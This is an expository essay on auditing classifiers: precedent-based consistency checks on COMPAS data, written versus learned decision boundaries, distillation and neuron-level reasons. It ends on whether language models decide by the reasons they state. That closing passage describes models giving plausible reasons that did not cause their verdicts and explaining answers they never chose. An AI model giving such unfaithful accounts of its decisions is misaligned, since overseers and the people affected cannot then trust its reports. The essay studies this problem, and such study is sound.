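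Nora's refusal may not be arbitrary by their definition, because the bank had no evidence that the other line would earn it more. It would become arbitrary if the bank could get better results at an acceptable cost by having many classifiers vote, as Cooper and colleagues propose. Their argument is most convincing for private lenders and employers. But a parole board has a legal duty to decide on proper grounds, and a prisoner can object that a random seed isn't one.

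Creel and Hellman worry most about scale, because if many lenders use the same classifier, or train different ones on the same data, all the lenders may refuse the same people. Being shut out of credit or work altogether is a serious harm that needs a justification, and an arbitrary method can't provide one. Even a method that serves the lenders' aims might not justify so much harm.

An auditor should therefore interpret disagreement between classifiers differently within one bank than across a market. Within one bank, it suggests that Nora's refusal was partly luck. Across a market, it can help her, because a second bank whose training produced the other line would give her the loan. A regulator could make decisions perfectly consistent between banks by requiring every lender to use the same classifier, but Nora could not get the loan from any lender if that classifier refused her.

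## Can past decisions serve as precedents for new ones?

An auditor who compares similar applicants must first decide how to measure similarity. Courts in common-law countries often make a simpler comparison, asking whether a new case is at least as strong as one they have already decided. An auditor could compare the bank's decisions in the same way, without knowing how much weight its classifier gives to income or debt. The bank refused Ines, who earns 40,000 euros and owes 15,000. Suppose it then lends to someone who earns 35,000 and owes 18,000. That applicant earns less than Ines and owes more, so if nothing else matters, no weighting of income against debt could justify the difference.

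The philosopher John Horty developed two formal models of reasoning from precedent. Researchers in AI and law have used one of them to justify and audit classifiers' outputs.

### When an outcome binds

In Horty's result model, a decision binds every later case that is at least as strong for the same outcome. This is called the a fortiori ("with stronger reason") constraint. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) illustrate it in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* with judgments of whether offenders have a high or low risk of reoffending. They use two facts, age and number of prior offences, and assume that youth and a long record both point to high risk.

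Suppose a judge has rated a 30-year-old with 5 prior offences as high risk. The judge must then give the same rating to a 24-year-old with 10, because being younger and having a longer record both point towards high risk. But the precedent doesn't settle the case of a 24-year-old with 3 prior offences, because the model has no weights for comparing the lower age with the shorter record.

A case base is a set of decided cases that serve as precedents. For two people F and G and an outcome s, the definitions are:

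- strength order: F is at least as strong as G for s if, on every fact, F's value favours s at least as much as G's value does
- forcing: a case base forces s for F if it contains a case G with outcome s, and F is at least as strong as G for s

Van Woerkom and colleagues give an example with six decided cases.

| Age | Prior offences | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | low risk |
| 35 | 5 | low risk |
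| 45 | 4 | low risk |
| 30 | 2 | high risk |
| 35 | 7 | high risk |
| 40 | 3 | high risk |

A case base is consistent if none of its cases forces the opposite outcome for another. This one is inconsistent because the 40-year-old with 3 offences got a high rating while the 35-year-old with 5 offences got a low one, even though being younger and having more offences both count towards a high rating. The other four cases have no conflicts, so the consistency percentage is 4/6, or 67%.

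A case is a landmark if no other case in the case base forces its outcome. The 45-year-old is not a landmark, because the low rating follows from that of the 35-year-old with 5 offences. The 35-year-old with 7 offences is not one either, because the high rating follows from that of the 40-year-old. The other four cases are landmarks. Van Woerkom and colleagues prove that the landmarks force the same outcomes as the whole case base, so a reader can sometimes learn what thousands of precedents require by reading only a handful.

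Precedents also leave some cases undecided. A 45-year-old with 7 offences is older than everyone the judge rated high and has a longer record than everyone the judge rated low, so the precedents don't require either rating. Adding more precedents will never settle every such case, since there could always be someone a year older with one more offence.

### When a reason binds too

Courts usually give reasons as well as results, and in Horty's reason model those reasons also bind. Van Woerkom's dissertation *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (2025) compares this model with the result model using factors, which are facts that either hold or don't. Suppose a court gives a low risk rating to a married man over 21 with a high-school diploma and no criminal record. His sex counts towards high risk, while his marriage, age and diploma count towards low risk.

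Under the result model, this decision binds later courts only when a person is over 21, married, has a diploma and has no record. Suppose the court adds that his age and diploma were enough to outweigh his sex. Under the reason model, later courts must then also give a low rating to an unmarried man over 21 who has a diploma and no record. They can still depart from the reason if such a man has a criminal record, because the first court never weighed age and education against a record. Schauer held that a stated reason commits a court unless something overrides it, and the reason model specifies that an opposing fact absent from the earlier case can do so.

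Van Woerkom proves that the result model imposes the same constraints as the reason model once we remove from each precedent every favourable fact that the court didn't cite. The models therefore differ only in that the reason model also requires the reasons for each decision, which training data rarely include. For example, the bank's files show that its staff refused applicant F, one of its six training examples, but not why. This is why researchers who treat training examples as precedents use the result model.

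### Citing training cases to justify an output

Prakken and Ratsma (2022), in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, justify a classifier's output by arguing from its training cases as a lawyer argues from precedents. Peters, Bex and Prakken (2023), in *Model- and data-agnostic justifications with A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation*, developed the method further. (This is Joeri Peters, not the philosopher Peters who wrote about regulative reasons.) A program plays both sides of an argument about the output. For Ines's refusal, it could go like this:

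1. The proponent cites F, whom the staff refused with an income of 38,000 euros and a debt of 12,000.
2. The opponent replies that Ines earns 2,000 more than F.
3. The proponent answers that she also owes 3,000 more, which compensates.
4. The opponent cites C, whom the staff approved with the same debt as Ines.
5. The proponent points out that Ines earns 12,000 less than C.

The proponent wins when the opponent has no moves left, and the user sees the argument as a diagram. Ines's case needs an argument because none of the six training examples forces a decision about her. When a precedent does force the output, the opponent has no relevant difference to point to, so the argument is very short. Peters and colleagues found that precedents forced the output for about 69% of 3,516 customers in a dataset on who leaves a telecoms company.

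They call the result a justification because the method never examines the classifier. The justification gives assumptions under which someone could defend the classifier's decision, but doesn't explain how the classifier behaves. In Ines's case, the bank's formula does count her extra debt for more than her extra income, so the third step happens to be true of the classifier. The program would produce the same argument even if the classifier had refused her because of her postcode.

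The claim that one difference compensates for another is the weakest step. In an example from Peters and colleagues, the classifier predicts that a customer, Charlie, will stay, and the proponent cites Alice, who stayed. Alice had received a gift and Charlie had not, but the proponent replies that Charlie's attendance at a recent event compensates. Alice had attended it too, so it is hard to see how it makes up for the missing gift. The method even allows an empty reply, which asserts that the differences don't matter without saying why. Someone who knows the business would have to say which replies are reasonable. In *Justifying Black-Box Predictions with Domain Knowledge* (2025), Peters, Bex and Prakken later turned to justifications that draw on such knowledge.

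Companies often keep their training data secret, and Peters and colleagues have seen privacy rules prevent Dutch police staff from seeing the training data for a classifier they use. They therefore also tested a version that cites the classifier's own earlier outputs as precedents. This brings the justification closer to what the classifier has learned, but it also means a mistake can be justified by citing earlier mistakes. They leave open which version is better, but insist that users should know which one they are getting.

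The Dutch police also use precedents to classify web shops, in a system that helps staff find fraudulent ones. The system labels a shop fraudulent or honest if a precedent forces that label, and otherwise leaves it unlabelled. The precedent it shows an analyst is what the label actually depended on, so citing it explains the label as well as justifying it. An analyst who disagrees can correct the label and add the facts the system missed.

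### Auditing COMPAS by its own precedents

An auditor can also treat a system's past outputs as precedents and check whether its other outputs respect them. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset*. COMPAS is a commercial program that the American company Northpointe, now called Equivant, developed in 1998. It uses a defendant's criminal history, age and other personal details to score three risks: failing to appear in court, reoffending and reoffending violently. It also recommends a level of supervision from 1 to 4.

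Each risk score comes in three forms. The raw score is a number such as 0.11, which means little by itself. A decile from 1 to 10 shows how the raw score compares with those of a norm group, a sample of the relevant population. The label is low risk for deciles 1 to 4, medium for 5 to 7 and high for 8 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published scores from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014, and alleged that COMPAS discriminated by race. Van Woerkom and colleagues report a consensus that ProPublica's analysis was flawed, but researchers still use the data.

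Since these scores have more than two values, precedents set upper and lower limits on new ones. Suppose COMPAS gave a 5 to a 30-year-old woman with one prior offence and an 8 to a 20-year-old man with four. A 25-year-old woman with two prior offences should then score at least 5, because she is younger than the first woman and has a longer record. She should score at most 8, because the man is younger than she is, has a longer record and belongs to the sex with the higher risk.

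The researchers checked the risk scores of 11,671 assessments against five facts: age, age at first arrest, sex, number of prior offences and whether the person had a partner. They then checked about 12,000 supervision levels against the three risk scores. They had to assume a direction for each input, for example that risk falls with age. They set the directions in three ways: by hand, from a linear regression, and from the correlation between each input and the output. Correlation gave the same percentages as setting the directions by hand, so the table leaves it out.

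| Output tested | By hand: raw | By hand: decile | By hand: label | Regression: raw | Regression: decile | Regression: label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to appear | 0% | 1% | 7% | 1% | 1% | 14% |
| Reoffending | 0% | 1% | 3% | 0% | 2% | 4% |
| Violent reoffending | 0% | 2% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Supervision level | 84% | 100% | 72% | 82% | 22% | 0% |

The column headings describe the form of the risk score under test in the first three rows, and the form of the risk scores used as inputs in the last row.

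Changing the directions made little difference for the risk scores, whose consistency was never above 14%, but a large difference for the supervision levels. Every level was consistent with the deciles when the directions were set by hand. When they came from the regression, only 22% were, and none was consistent with the labels. This is probably because the three risk scores overlap, and a regression with overlapping inputs can give one of them the wrong sign. A higher risk score would then count in the audit as a reason for less supervision. An auditor should therefore publish the directions along with the percentage.

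### Why were the risk scores so inconsistent?

The low percentages are surprising because COMPAS's developers say it uses regression models. For violent reoffending, they describe a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest, history of violence, vocational education and history of noncompliance. Van Woerkom proves that a model of this type is 100% consistent if the auditor has all its inputs and knows whether each one raises or lowers the score. If every input points at least as strongly towards high risk for one person as for another, every term in the first person's sum is at least as large, and so is the total.

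Van Woerkom and colleagues conclude that missing inputs are the most likely cause. ProPublica's data lack the last three terms of that sum and the drug problems that feed into the general reoffending score. Suppose the 25-year-old woman scored 4, below her lower limit of 5. That would look inconsistent, but it would no longer look so if we knew that the 30-year-old had a much more serious drug problem.

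This diagnosis is plausible but unproven. In the dissertation, van Woerkom repeated the test on a fuller dataset, with 9 inputs for general reoffending and 13 for violent reoffending, and the raw scores were still 0% consistent. Some inputs were still missing, so the result neither refutes nor supports the diagnosis. Rudin and colleagues raised another possibility, that COMPAS scores don't depend linearly on age. That would cause conflicts only if the score rose with age over some range, because a score that always falls with age still respects the assumed direction. The audit therefore cannot show whether COMPAS scores people inconsistently. It could if Equivant gave an auditor every input, even if the company kept its weights secret.

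### The data error that the audit exposed

The results for the supervision levels are puzzling for a different reason. Replacing exact inputs with broader bands makes more cases comparable, so it can create conflicts but never remove them. The fall from 100% with deciles to 72% with labels fits this rule, but the rise from 84% with raw scores to 100% with deciles should be impossible.

Van Woerkom and colleagues traced the rise to pairs of people like these two men. The first had raw scores of 21 for failure to appear, 0.14 for reoffending and −0.95 for violent reoffending, and COMPAS recommended supervision level 3. The second had lower raw scores on all three (19, 0.11 and −1.21) but received level 4. The levels conflict if one compares raw scores but not if one compares deciles, because the first man's reoffending score of 0.14 became a 7 and the second man's 0.11 became an 8.

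A higher raw score should never give a lower decile. When the researchers converted the raw scores using the thresholds in COMPAS's own guide, they reproduced only 2% of the deciles for failure to appear, 6% for reoffending and 28% for violent reoffending. They called this an error in the dataset and listed possible causes, including data entry mistakes and the use of more than one norm group.

Van Woerkom now attributes the problem to several norm groups. A program reconstructed these groups by linking each pair of assessments with contradictory conversions and putting linked assessments in different groups. It needed three groups for general reoffending and three for failure to appear, but only one for violent reoffending. For general reoffending, two of the groups were more than 99.5% male, although the program had no information about sex.

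The reconstructed thresholds convert a raw reoffending score of 0 to a decile of 8 in the mixed group and 6 or 7 in the two male groups, so the same raw score counts as "high risk" for some people and "medium risk" for others. Many studies, including ProPublica's, compare deciles across all defendants as if they were on one scale. Equivant doesn't publish its norm groups, so the reconstruction may be wrong in detail, but the reversed deciles show that no single conversion table can account for the data.

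Supervision levels probably scored 100%, the highest consistency in the audit, because the program sets them by a published rule. A manual for New York's version of COMPAS describes how the program sets the level, and van Woerkom reports that this description matches the Broward County data. Van Woerkom also proposes auditing bail decisions by magistrates in Pennsylvania, which would provide a consistency figure for human decisions to compare with those for COMPAS.

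### When the past cases were not decisions

In *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, Van Woerkom and colleagues also tested COMPAS data but used a different outcome, whether each person actually reoffended within two years. This dataset had 5,873 cases and was only 8.1% consistent. Two of its 88 landmarks caused much of the conflict: a 23-year-old man with 11 prior offences who did not reoffend, and a 49-year-old woman with no prior offences who did. Treating her case as a precedent would imply that 2,296 people reoffended when they did not.

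This is unsurprising, because her reoffending was an event, not a judgment that others had to follow. The researchers then kept only age and prior offences and replaced the real outcomes with a written rule's predictions. The rule predicts reoffending for anyone aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone of any age with more than three. The resulting 907 cases were fully consistent and had only six landmarks.

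The difference matters when a method justifies its outputs by citing training cases. The bank's training examples are decisions by its staff, so Ines can reasonably ask the bank to follow them. A tool trained on records of who reoffended has no past decisions to follow. Citing the 49-year-old woman's case against another defendant shows only that someone with a good record once reoffended.

The study also included data on telecoms customers, where consistency was 59.2% when correlation set the directions and 95.6% when logistic regression did. Van Woerkom and colleagues take such increases as a sign that logistic regression sets directions better. But the number of landmarks also rose, from 1,259 to 6,009 out of 7,010 cases, which means that most customers' outcomes no longer followed from anyone else's. A case base in which no two cases were comparable would be 100% consistent but useless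 as a set of precedents, and the telecoms data may look consistent mainly because few cases constrain one another.

### When features interact

The result model assumes that each fact counts in the same direction whatever the other facts are. Van Woerkom and colleagues cite a counterexample from Prakken and Sartor. Heat and rain may each be a reason not to go jogging, but together they may be a reason to go. If a runner stays at home on a hot, dry day, then under the model she must also stay at home on a hot, wet day, because the rain counts as one more reason against jogging, even though it would have cooled her down.

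A fictional welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital shows how much this can distort an audit. The hospital must be less than a certain distance away for an in-patient and at least that far for an out-patient, so distance has no fixed direction. In a version with only four features (age, sex, type of patient and distance), about two thirds of the decisions were consistent, but none of the approvals was, because a single refusal conflicted with all of them. Every decision had followed a written rule without error, so the conflicts came entirely from the auditor's assumption that distance has a fixed direction. When van Woerkom and colleagues built a version without distance, sex or type of patient, consistency was 100%.

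The same could happen at the bank, where an officer counted a debt against Ines and in Farah's favour. Particularists would expect many such cases. An auditor who knows about an interaction can sometimes allow for it by treating "hot and wet" as a separate fact, but the interactions inside a neural network are usually unknown. A conflict between two of its decisions may therefore result from an interaction nobody noticed, and the auditor should look for one before calling the network inconsistent.

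### When precedents conflict

Real case bases nearly always contain conflicts, because the people who label cases make mistakes, disagree or rely on unrecorded facts. In the case base of six, a 37-year-old with 4 prior offences must get a high rating because the 40-year-old with 3 got one, but must also get a low rating because the 35-year-old with 5 got a low one.

Prakken and Ratsma dealt with conflicts by deleting as few cases as possible until the rest were consistent, which for one dataset meant leaving out more than 11% of them. Peters and colleagues keep all the cases and prefer to cite precedents with more authority. The simplest version of their measure is:

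- authority = agreeing cases / (agreeing cases + disagreeing cases)

A precedent's authority depends only on cases at least as strong for its outcome as the precedent itself. The precedent is included among the agreeing cases, and the preferred version of the measure also considers the total number of agreeing cases. On a sample of 6,000 COMPAS records, the original way of choosing precedents produced 492,176 conflicts in which a cited precedent pointed to the opposite outcome. Choosing precedents by authority removed all of them. On 6,000 US Supreme Court cases, it reduced the number of conflicts from 62,600 to 16.

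The method improves the citations but does not remove the disagreement in the data. For the 37-year-old, the high-risk and low-risk precedents both have an authority of 2/3, because each has two cases for it and one against. The method always searches for a precedent that matches the classifier's output, so it could be used to justify either rating equally well. A defendant would need to see both precedents to know this.

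In 2022, Ilaria Canavotto proposed a theory of what a court may decide when its precedents conflict. As Peters and colleagues summarise it, the court is sometimes required to decide for one side and sometimes free to decide for either. It doesn't have to resolve the old conflicts, but its new decision must not add another.

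## What is lost when the boundary is not written down?

SmartCredit's weights produce a score for every possible applicant, whereas precedents leave some cases open. Yet the bank has no rule it can show Ines. Every classifier has a decision boundary, but when that boundary exists only in the weights, people lose several things a written rule would give them. They can sometimes recover part of what they lost.

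### When is a boundary explicit?

A boundary can be implicit even when nobody has hidden it. Zerilli describes a neural network as a "mathematical glass box" because anyone who has the weights can carry out every step of the calculation, and he calls such a system tractable. A system is also intelligible if a trained person can inspect how its parts work, and fathomable if a person can take in all of it at once. The bank's written rule is all three. A very long list of rules is intelligible but not fathomable. A large network is only tractable, and Zerilli puts human beings in the same class.

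In *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990), the cognitive scientist David Kirsh argued that our ordinary ideas about explicitness are inconsistent. "The fifth root of 3125" is written on the page, but most readers have to work out that it means 5. Kirsh therefore tied explicitness to processing: information is explicit for someone who can get at it in a short, fixed time, and less explicit the more computation it takes. Explicitness is then a matter of degree and depends on the reader. *Explicitness with psychological ground* keeps the idea of degrees but adds a condition on how the information is stored.

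Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a related idea a formula. In standard information theory, an encrypted message carries as much information as the plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decode it. Xu and colleagues count only what a limited reader can use:

- usable information = H(Y) − H(Y given X)

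Here X is the information the reader has, and H is the uncertainty about Y that remains when she uses the best prediction method available to her. Suppose Ines wants to know whether a bank's threshold is 20,000 euros, or 16,000 euros plus twice the debt, and both are equally likely. Her uncertainty is one bit, as with a coin toss. A sentence stating the rule removes that uncertainty, so it gives her one bit. If the bank gives her the weights of a large network instead and she can't work out the threshold from them, she gets zero bits. A reader with unlimited computing power would get one bit from either the sentence or the weights.

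Whether the classifier itself uses the rule is a separate question. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, draws on a distinction from the philosopher Martin Davies. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if it stores the rule and retrieves it to reach a decision, as a clerk does with the bank's manual. It merely conforms to a rule if its outputs happen to fit the rule. Tacit knowledge lies between these two, where no part of the system states the rule but a single internal structure produces all the decisions of one kind.

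The bank's small network has such a structure. Both of its hidden units use income minus twice the debt minus 20, and every refusal depends on the second unit, b. If an engineer held b at zero, the network would approve everyone. A table listing a decision for each possible applicant would follow the same rule, but changing one entry would affect only one kind of applicant.

### A standard that people can know in advance

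With the written rule, Ines could learn in January that she has to pay off 5,000 euros, and apply in June. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016), legal philosophers ask for norms that are general, public, clear and laid down in advance, so that people can use them to plan. The legal philosopher Waldron says the best-known list of such demands is Lon Fuller's, which includes publicity, prospectivity and intelligibility.

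A learned boundary makes it difficult for an institution to be open about its criteria, even if it wants to be. Smuha (2024), in *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law*, points out that the criteria in a data-driven system may come from patterns in the data, in which case nobody decided on them beforehand. Institutions also have less need to be open. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) argues that law has to be public to be effective, since people cannot follow rules they don't know. But a system that blocks an action before anyone can take it works just as well in secret.

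Publishing SmartCredit's weights would satisfy publicity but not intelligibility. A better substitute would be a web page where people could enter their own figures and see the result. Ines could then plan almost as well as she could with a written rule, though only for the figures she tried, and only until the bank retrained the classifier. These principles apply mainly to governments. A private lender may have good grounds for keeping its boundary secret, for example if applicants would misreport their figures to get past it, but a parole board or a benefits office has much weaker grounds for secrecy.

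### A ground that people can contest

Idaho gives adults with developmental disabilities a yearly care budget, which the state's software calculates from an assessment of their needs. The software sets an amount rather than a class, but it raises the same problem. In July 2011 the state changed the formula, and many budgets fell. The notices gave the new amount without explaining the decrease, according to Midpage's summary of the resulting lawsuit. The state then called its formula a trade secret and refused to disclose it, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, represented the people affected and obtained an injunction that stopped the cuts.

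The litigation revealed several faults in the formula. According to a passage that Smuha quotes, a person with "other neurological impairment(s)" received $8,095 less because of that impairment. Needing total support with laundry reduced the budget by $4,201, and needing help with eating reduced it by $5,715. The likely cause was overlapping inputs, as in the regression on the COMPAS risk scores.

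Idaho's formula was written down all along, but only the state could read it. Secrecy can therefore do as much harm as an unwritten boundary, though it is easier to fix because a court can order disclosure. Once people could read the weights, they could raise an objection that applied to everyone with such an impairment, not only to one plaintiff. If the state had used a large neural network, experts could have added an impairment to many files and seen the budget fall, but the state could have replied that those files were unusual.

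Reading the formula's list of weights would not have revealed problems with the data behind it. The ACLU says the state had to throw out two thirds of its historical records before it built the formula, because of data entry errors and figures that made no sense.

### Contradictions that people can find by reading

Suppose a lending manual contains the rules "approve anyone who has never missed a payment" and "refuse anyone whose debt is more than half their income". A careful reader can see that these rules conflict for a punctual applicant with large debts, before any such person applies. A network gives each application only one output, so it can't give conflicting decisions on a single application. It can still treat two like cases differently, but an auditor has to find such a pair to detect the inconsistency.

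Suppose the network treats one pair of like cases in 10,000 inconsistently, and the auditor draws such pairs at random. The chance that n pairs contain no instance is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, she needs:

- n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

If a classifier treats one in 10,000 pairs of files inconsistently, an auditor needs to check about 30,000 pairs, or 60,000 files, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one inconsistent pair. With 10,000 pairs, her chance is only 63%. If she checks 30,000 and finds none, she can be fairly confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, but a million similar pairs could still include almost 100 inconsistent ones.

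The bank's formula, by contrast, is score = 0.1 × income − 0.2 × debt − 2. An auditor can see from the minus sign in front of 0.2 that, in every possible pair of applicants with the same income, the one with more debt gets the lower score.

The contrast is weaker for long rulebooks. A hundred yes-or-no conditions allow about 10³⁰ combinations, and no known method can always find every conflict among such rules quickly. Auditors of networks can also do better than random sampling by searching near suspected faults or using the verifiers described earlier. The contrast still holds for Ines, who can read a short rule but has neither a verifier nor 60,000 files.

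### Repairs that leave other cases alone

Suppose the bank reviews Ines's file and decides that refusing her was a mistake. In the small network, b equals −0.5 × income + 1 × debt + 10. An engineer lowers the 10 to 5, which makes b zero for Ines, and the network approves her. But it now also approves D, E and F, the three training applicants the staff refused.

Lowering the 20,000 euro figure in the written rule to 10,000 would have the same effect. But anyone reading the new rule could see who it affects, and the bank could instead add an exception for cases like Ines's. None of the network's eight numbers represents only cases like hers.

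In larger networks, some repairs do spread sensibly. Budding discusses an experiment by Meng and colleagues (2022), who looked for where a language model stores the location of the Eiffel Tower. They scrambled the model's internal activity until it gave wrong answers, then restored one part at a time to see which part brought back "Paris". When they rewrote the weights there to put the tower in Berlin, the model also changed its answers to related prompts, writing, for example, that people walking to the tower pass the Brandenburg Gate.

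Budding takes this as preliminary evidence that the model had tacit knowledge of the fact. Davies had denied that neural networks could have such knowledge, because they represent the same word differently in different contexts. Budding replies that modern language models represent similar inputs similarly, which may be enough for one structure to handle them all.

If a classifier has such a structure for each kind of case, one edit can correct every case of that kind. The engineers must still run other kinds of cases through the classifier to find out whether the edit changed its decisions on them.

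### Knowing which cases are close

Applicant C earns 52,000 euros and owes 15,000, so she is only 2,000 above the bank's boundary. Jonas has the same debt and is 10,000 above it. A loan officer who knows these margins can check C's payslips more carefully and leave Jonas's alone.

A network's boundary is not written down, so it is harder to know which cases are close to it. Hornischer and Leitgeb trained a network to read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy, then added noise designed to mislead it. Its accuracy fell to 69.9% at one noise level and to 27.1% at a higher one. People can often still read digits with this kind of noise. Many images that the network had classified correctly were therefore close to its boundary, in directions that no person would think to check.

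The self-consistency scores of Cooper and colleagues are a partial substitute for a written boundary. They mark a case as doubtful but don't show how far it is from the boundary.

### No rule is explicit all the way down

A sceptic could object that written rules don't provide these things either. In an 1895 dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but won't draw the conclusion. He first wants Achilles to add the premise that if those premises are true, the conclusion is true. The tortoise accepts that too, then asks for another premise linking all of these to the conclusion, and so on without end. A clerk could likewise agree that Jonas meets the bank's condition for approval, but ask for a second rule requiring him to apply the first.

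In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who has learned to add 2 but, after reaching 1,000, writes 1,004 and 1,008. The pupil thinks he is going on in the same way. Any written instruction meant to correct him could also be misunderstood. Similarly, a clerk might double every debt up to 100,000 euros, triple the larger ones, and insist that "twice the debt" had always meant this.

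In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out that a rule banning vehicles from a park clearly covers cars, but it is uncertain whether it covers roller skates. He called this uncertainty "open texture". The bank's rule has it too, since "debt" might or might not include a student loan that people repay only when they earn enough. Legislators sometimes want such vagueness. Smuha cites a Belgian law that lets migrants apply for a residence permit from within the country in "exceptional circumstances", a phrase that leaves room for events nobody foresaw.

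Carroll and Wittgenstein show that applying any written rule takes abilities that nobody has written down. This is as true for a clerk as for a network. A written rule can still be explicit in Kirsh's sense, which requires only that the reader can use it with little work. Clerks who have learned arithmetic agree on what twice 15,000 is, so Ines can still plan by the published rule, and a reader can still notice that two clauses conflict.

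Open texture does more harm. Applicants with student loans can't plan reliably, and an exception that the bank writes for Ines may cover more cases than it intended. The rule also identifies only some marginal cases. It shows who is 2,000 euros from the line, but not whose loan may fail to count as a debt. But people can contest a vague word, so Ines can argue that her loan isn't a debt in the relevant sense. A classifier's inputs are vague in the same way, but a clerk decides what counts when typing in a number, and Ines may never learn that the clerk made a choice.

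### Models that people can read

A bank can avoid most of these losses by using a classifier that people can read, as Rudin recommends. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026), she and her co-authors tried to write down the boundaries of human judges. The study covered 22,361 decisions in Harris County, Texas, about whether to release people on a personal bond, which requires no cash bail. Most were made by 21 magistrates. For each magistrate, a program listed every small decision tree that predicted the decisions about as well as the best one did.

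Trees with at most five levels reproduced at least 85% of decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates. But the magistrates denied a personal bond in 82.5% of all cases, so a rule that always predicted denial would have done nearly as well overall. The 85% figure also excludes the cases that every good tree got wrong, which made up between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's decisions. When the researchers read the records for a sample of these exceptions, all of them involved errors in the data, charges in other counties, or details from the hearing that were missing from the database.

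Manchanda and colleagues found that 1,188 decision trees fitted one magistrate's decisions about equally well, and such trees may use completely different facts. A tree can therefore match a magistrate's decisions without showing what she relied on. Similarly, the outputs of a network that tells cats from dogs may fit both a rule about ears and a rule about pupils.

Written rules still make differences between deciders easy to see. One rule the researchers extracted shows that two of the magistrates disagree in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. A defence lawyer could use that rule in ways she could not use thousands of separate decisions.

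If a court or bank made its decisions with a written decision tree, the tree would define the boundary exactly. This is realistic when the inputs are a few dozen facts about a person. It is much less realistic for photographs, because even an exact rule about pixels would mean nothing to a reader.

### Turning a network into rules

Institutions that already have a network can try distillation, which means training a simpler model to copy its decisions. They don't need new labelled examples, because the network can label as many invented cases as they like. Suppose the bank distils its network into a tree that tests one figure at a time. The result might look like this, in thousands of euros:

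| Debt | Income required |
|---|---|
| under 4 | 24 |
| 4 to under 8 | 32 |
| 8 to under 12 | 40 |
| 12 to under 16 | 48 |
| 16 to 20 | 56 |

If debts are spread evenly between 0 and 20,000 euros and incomes between 20,000 and 60,000, this table agrees with the network on about 95% of applicants. All the errors involve people within 4,000 euros of the line. For example, the table approves someone who earns 41,000 and owes 11,000, but the network refuses them. Distilled rules are therefore least reliable for applicants near the line, who most need an exact answer.

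Compilation avoids such errors, but only for fairly small networks with yes-or-no features. For a larger network, Rudin's argument applies, and any rules short enough to read will be wrong about some of its decisions. The bank can instead discard the network and decide by the table, which would then describe every decision correctly. Whether that costs the bank money depends on which applicants repay their loans, not on how closely the table matches the network.

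### What a neuron "speaks for"

Hornischer and Leitgeb keep the network and try to describe its parts in the language of reasons. They choose a set of situations, such as 1,024 test images with their labels, and record how active a neuron is in each. This list of numbers is the neuron's reasons vector. To find out how strongly the neuron speaks for a proposition A, such as "the image shows a 3", they treat the numbers as evidence that shifts a probability P to a new value P′:

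- P′(A) = (sum of e^x × P(w) over the situations w in which A is true) / (the same sum over all situations)
- strength = ½ × ln [ (P′(A) / P′(not A)) / (P(A) / P(not A)) ]

Here x is the neuron's activity in situation w. A positive strength means the neuron counts in favor of A, and a negative strength means it counts against A.

Unit b in the bank's small network has an activity of 0 for applicants A and B, whom the network approves, and 5 for D and E, whom it refuses. The four applicants are equally likely. The probability of "refused" rises from 50% to about 99.3%, which multiplies the odds by e⁵, or about 148. The strength is half the natural logarithm of that factor, or 2.5.

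In the digit network, neurons in early layers had low strengths and those in later layers had high ones. To test whether the strengths matched what the neurons did, Hornischer and Leitgeb changed the activity of 20 neurons in a late layer. When they reversed the 20 that counted most strongly against the correct digit, the network stopped giving that digit in every case, for all digits except 1. Changing the 20 neurons that counted most strongly for a particular wrong digit made the network give that digit only about 60% of the time for most digits.

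The second result is the better evidence. Severely disturbing 20 neurons might well make a network change its answer whatever those neurons represent, but a random error would produce one particular wrong digit only about one time in nine. In a small language model that judged film reviews, changing ten values in the last layer turned correct "positive" verdicts into "negative" ones 97.9% of the time, and the reverse 98.6% of the time, but that model had only two possible answers, so any error would produce the opposite verdict.

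Hornischer and Leitgeb also trained a digit network to give its output neurons stronger reasons for the right labels. Success at producing a chosen digit rose to between 60% and 80% for all ten digits. Under misleading noise, the network was 78.6% accurate where the ordinary one was 69.9% accurate, and 44.6% where the ordinary one was 27.1%. It was just as accurate as the ordinary one on normal images, so this training may make fewer clear cases marginal.

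The strength with which a neuron speaks for a class doesn't alone establish that the neuron is one of the classifier's reasons, because that strength depends on which situations the researchers chose. Suppose D and E live in the north of the city, and A and B in the south. By the same calculation, b speaks for "lives in the north" with a strength of 2.5, although the network never receives an address. Interventions, which test how a neuron affects the output, show that b causes refusals, so its activity is an explanatory reason.

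Even then, "b speaks for refusal" states only the conclusion that the neuron supports, and Ines already knows that the bank refused her. She wants to know which fact about her led to the refusal. Since b depends on her debt and income, those two figures are the reasons in Baum and colleagues' functional sense. The neuron, like Othello's belief, is only the state through which they had their effect.

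## Do language models decide by the reasons they state?

The bank's small network outputs only a number, which doesn't explain why it refused Ines. A language model is a neural network that outputs text instead, one piece at a time, with each piece depending on all the text before it. If the bank gives such a model Ines's file and asks for a decision, the model can write "refuse" and a sentence about her debts. That sentence reads like a loan officer's reason, but the model might have refused her because of her postcode instead.

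### Before or after the verdict

If a model writes "refuse" before it writes its reason, the written reason can't have influenced the verdict. It may still accurately describe why the model refused. But the verdict is already part of the model's input when it writes the reason, and it can write a reason for either verdict. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, made a model explain answers it had not chosen, much as participants in the choice-blindness experiments explained choices they had not made.

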